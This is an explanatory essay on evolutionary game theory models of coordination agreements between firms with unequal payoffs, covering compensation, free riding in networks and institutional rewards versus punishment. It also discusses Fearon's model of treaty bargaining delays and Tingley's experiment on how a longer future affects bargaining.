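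At α = 0.5, the firms earn 4 in total if both adopt H and 6 if they differ. As in a cooperation dilemma, the outcome with the larger total is unstable, because the firm with L can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to H. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the firms would do worst of all if both gave up H. The efficient outcome is also unequal, and without a payment the firm with L would prefer that both adopt H. The fishermen whose spots are worth 5 and 2 are in the same position, so their rotation needs a threat.

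With ε = 1, agreements are viable up to α = 0.583, but above α = 1/3 there is no coordination problem for them to solve. If $b_H$ is 3 instead of 6, the boundary between the two kinds of game moves to α = 2/3. Agreements with ε = 1 are then also viable up to exactly 2/3, so the firms always face an anti-coordination game when an agreement is worth making.

Below the boundary, an agreement mainly has to settle which firm takes which technology, and a visible role would be enough for that. If the older firm always took H, the two would average 3, more than the 2.5 they get after paying for an agreement, and neither would gain by departing from the rule. Above the boundary, a role has no effect, and compensation has to make the other firm willing to accept an outcome it would otherwise leave. The enhanced coordination that Ogbo and colleagues report combines these two effects.

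### What the fair payment takes for granted

Once the payment is 1.5, both firms earn 2.5 and neither minds which technology it gets. The compensation removes the disagreement and leaves a game with one good outcome, much like the one in which people commit to helping. But this works only if one player can transfer some of its payoff to the other. Firms can pay each other, and a Bach lover can buy dinner. Two animals that dispute a territory usually have nothing to offer each other, and some disputes between people, such as whose language a couple speaks at home, are hard to settle by offering something else in return.

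The firms must also know what each outcome is worth to the other. A firm that will be paid for giving way gains by exaggerating how much it would lose, just as friends exaggerate how much they like Bach when the one who cares more gets to choose.

Compensation also creates a temptation not to pay. Without payments, an agreement to go to Bach is self-enforcing. But if the Bach lover has promised the other friend 0.5 in return, the Bach lover does better to keep the money once the concert is over. The coordination problem now includes a small cooperation dilemma, so the agreement needs the threat of δ, which it didn't need without the payment.

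The payoffs alone do not make the fair payment evolve. In a population where everyone accepts, proposers who want H and pay only 0.5 instead of 1.5 keep 3.5 when their own proposal goes through and leave the partner with 1.5. When a stingy proposer meets a fair one, and each is equally likely to be the one who proposes, the stingy one averages 3 and the fair one 2. Two proposers of the same kind average 2.5. Stingy proposers therefore earn half a point more than fair ones would against any partner, and they spread. The fair payment needs some other protection, such as partners who refuse bad offers or a custom about what is fair. *Emergence of coordination with asymmetric benefits via prior commitment* (2019), which presented the first version of the model, had already concluded that how a deal resolves the unequal benefits is more decisive than the size of those benefits.

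### More than two firms

Ogbo and colleagues extended the game to groups that do best with a certain mixture of technologies. They found that agreements matter most when the group needs a lot of diversity. Random choice is a poor substitute for an agreement in such groups. Suppose five firms do best if exactly two of them adopt H. Without coordinating, the best they can do is for each to adopt H independently with a probability of 40%, which produces the right split 35% of the time. If only one should adopt H, the best probability is 20%, and they succeed 41% of the time. If all five should adopt it, each can do so with certainty, and they always succeed.

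Compensation among five firms works as it does between two. If two firms earn 5 each with H, three earn 1 each with L, and the agreement costs 1 in total, the five firms have 12 to share, or 2.4 each. Each H firm pays 2.6, which covers 1.4 for each L firm and the cost of the agreement.

Pairwise agreements are less adequate when firms compete in a network. *Shake on it* (Ogbo, Theodor Cimpeanu, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2022) extends the technology game to networks of firms. Any such network can raise a difficulty that appears with just three firms, if each competes with the other two and must use the same technology against both. At α = 0.5, all three adopt H and earn 4 each. If one switches to L, it earns 2 and the other two earn 7 each, so the total rises from 12 to 16.

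But if only two of the firms negotiate, their combined earnings would rise only from 8 to 9, and an agreement costing 1 would cancel that gain. The third firm would gain 3 without paying anything. Each H firm would prefer that the other pay the compensation, so the agreement that solves the coordination problem creates a free-rider problem of its own. An agreement among all three would be well worth its cost.

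In *Local coordination under bounded rationality*, simulated firms on a network often got stuck in inefficient outcomes or cycled endlessly. Side payments and property rights greatly improved the outcomes, even though the firms were very short-sighted. According to the study, the firms benefited because the network partly separates their incentives. In a triangle, every firm's choice affects all the others, so the triangle is perhaps an unfavourable case.

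### Paying people to join or to keep their word

An institution that arranges agreements has to persuade people to join them and then to keep them. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) examines how to divide a limited budget between these two tasks. In its version of the technology game, a third party sets up the agreement and the two firms share its cost. A strategy specifies whether to join, which technology to adopt if there is no agreement, and whether to keep an agreement once there is one, which again makes eight strategies. A firm that breaks the agreement adopts its usual technology whatever the other firm does and, if that technology is H, does not pay the compensation it owes.

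The institution has a budget of u per firm. It spends a fraction γ on rewarding every firm that joins, and the rest on either rewarding firms that keep the agreement or punishing firms that break it. The simulations compare two games, one with $b_H$ = 6 and one with $b_H$ = 3, mostly at α = 0.5 and ε = 1.

The abstract states that reward "consistently yields greater coordination success" than punishment. That holds when the whole budget goes on compliance (γ = 0), where reward led at every budget the study tried. The maps that vary both u and γ are less uniform:

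| | $b_H$ = 6 | $b_H$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of game at α = 0.5** | H dominates | Anti-coordination |
| **Gain from breaking an agreement with a firm that keeps it** | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Largest lead for reward** | 0.015 | 0.31 |
| **Largest lead for punishment** | 0.075 | 0.11 |

Reward and punishment are compared by how often the population coordinates. In the game with $b_H$ = 6, punishment usually did better, especially at moderate values of γ, but never by much. In the game with $b_H$ = 3, reward did better for most combinations of u and γ, but punishment did better around u = 0.9 and γ = 0.6.

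Compared with both firms adopting H, a fair agreement raises each firm's payoff by 0.5 in both games, from 2 to 2.5 in one and from 0.5 to 1 in the other. The first game therefore doesn't seem to have the naturally strong incentives to coordinate that Ogbo and colleagues describe. The games differ in the temptation to cheat. If one firm breaks the agreement and the other honors it, the firm that cheats keeps the compensation, which is half the difference between b and c and so is larger when the outcome is more unequal.

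This explains much of what happened at u = 1. Suppose the only firms are those that would adopt H without an agreement, and some keep agreements while others break them. When $b_H$ is 6, keeping agreements is risk dominant only if the institution spends more than 1.5 per firm on compliance. A budget of 1 is too small for that, and coordination stayed low however the institution divided the money. When $b_H$ is 3, neither kind of firm is risk dominant without an incentive, so a little spending on compliance is enough to favour keeping agreements. In the simulations, reward kept coordination close to its maximum until more than 90% of the budget went on joining.

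Punishment's small advantage in the game with the stronger temptation may come from how it affects firms that join and then cheat. If the institution rewards compliance, these firms still collect γu for joining. If it punishes cheating, it takes back (1 − γ)u, which leaves them worse off for having joined whenever γ is below one half. Attracting cheats is a serious drawback when the temptation to cheat is strong. When the temptation is weak, getting firms to join is the bigger problem, and a reward for compliance makes joining more attractive.

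The same reasoning appears in a Prisoner's Dilemma version of the model. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, found that reward produced more cooperation than punishment except when both the budget and the cost of joining were low. Punishment cannot reach people who never join, but a reward gives joiners an advantage over them. With a budget of 2 and a cooperation payoff of 1, keeping agreements was risk dominant up to a joining cost of 6 under reward and only 2 under punishment. Spending part of the budget to encourage joining helped in most cases, and it helped punishment more than reward. The higher the cost of joining, the larger that part should be.

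Han co-authored the technology models, which all rest on similar assumptions: imitation under the Fermi rule, rare mutations and, except in the network version, a population that mixes evenly. The models show what agreements could do if institutions can observe who kept their word, but they aren't evidence of how people behave when negotiating agreements.

### Bargaining over the terms

The fair payment is one of many that both firms would accept. If refusing an agreement means that both adopt H and earn 2, a firm that takes L in the example gains from any payment above 1, and the proposer gains from any payment below 2. The firms can still disagree about the price. This is the same kind of dispute as the original one over who would get 5 and who would get 1, but it is smaller because the acceptable payments span only one point.

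This is the bargaining problem that Fearon identified in treaties between states. In his model, two states choose between two treaties, and each prefers a different one. Until one state concedes, neither gets the benefits of a treaty and both suffer losses from not having one. After one concedes, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state that cheats gains for a while before the other notices.

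In the second stage, a treaty is easier to enforce if the states notice cheating quickly, lose a lot without a treaty, or expect a long future. Between equally powerful states, an even treaty is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. Compensation that evens out the terms should therefore make an agreement easier to accept and to keep, as long as somebody can enforce the compensation.

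In the first stage, where a long future delays agreement, the model also predicts by how much. Let x be what one state gets from its preferred treaty and y what it gets from the other, with the second state receiving 1 − x and 1 − y. Write c₁ and c₂ for the yearly costs of having no treaty, and r for the rate at which the states discount the future. If the states don't settle at once, the expected delay is

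$$\frac{x-y}{r\,[\,1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\,]}.$$

Fearon's example has x = 1, y = 0 and costs of 5 each, so winning is worth about 20% more than losing. The states take a year on average to agree at a discount rate of 10% a year, and five years at 2%.

These figures describe the slowest equilibrium, and the model has others in which one state is likely to concede immediately. In the slowest equilibrium, each state's expected payoff is exactly what it would get by conceding on the first day, whatever the discount rate. Greater patience makes the standoff last longer but doesn't increase the proportion of the treaty's value lost to delay.

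Fearon's cases fit the argument fairly well. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, states made the key concessions only as the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. In the 1950s, the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles opposed giving up bargaining power in the arms race for little in return, because he thought the Soviet economy could not keep up. Border disputes, where a settlement would last indefinitely, can go on for a very long time, as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has. Governments that want to intervene together in currency markets for a few weeks usually agree quickly.

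As Fearon acknowledges, none of this is a test, because it is hard to measure how much a government discounts the future. There is also a selection problem. States negotiate seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result, so studies of negotiations will find much hard bargaining and little worry about cheating. They will miss the agreements that were never seriously negotiated because nobody could have enforced them. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere was negotiated partly because each side could easily detect the other's tests.

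The most direct objection is that real negotiators have more than two treaties to choose from. If they can divide the gains in any proportion and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate. The two firms are in this position, since they can settle on any price between 1 and 2. But negotiators seldom know how badly the other side needs a deal, and a state that gives in at once reveals that it needs one badly. Holding out then serves as a costly signal. Fearon concludes that theory doesn't settle the question, since some models with private information predict quick agreement as the loss from delay shrinks, and others predict slow agreement.

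Standoffs can also be shorter when several parties negotiate, because the others can go ahead without whoever holds out. When discussions with Britain stalled during talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany hinted that they might form their own free trade area. The risk of exclusion works like impatience, at least for states that the others can do without. Lasting institutions also help in ways that Fearon's two-treaty model leaves out. They let states trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, build up precedents that make some terms the obvious ones, and make it more politically damaging to wreck the talks. Taking turns, where possible, also removes most of the reason to hold out.

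*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) gives some experimental support to the idea that a longer future can do harm. In its laboratory experiment, people repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and a higher chance of meeting again led to less efficient outcomes, as the paper's model predicted. The mechanism is different from Fearon's. A party that expects to be stronger later can't credibly promise not to use its strength, and a longer future makes breaking that promise more damaging. A payment like δ would address this commitment problem if someone could enforce it against the stronger party, but it would not help two states that simply want different treaties.
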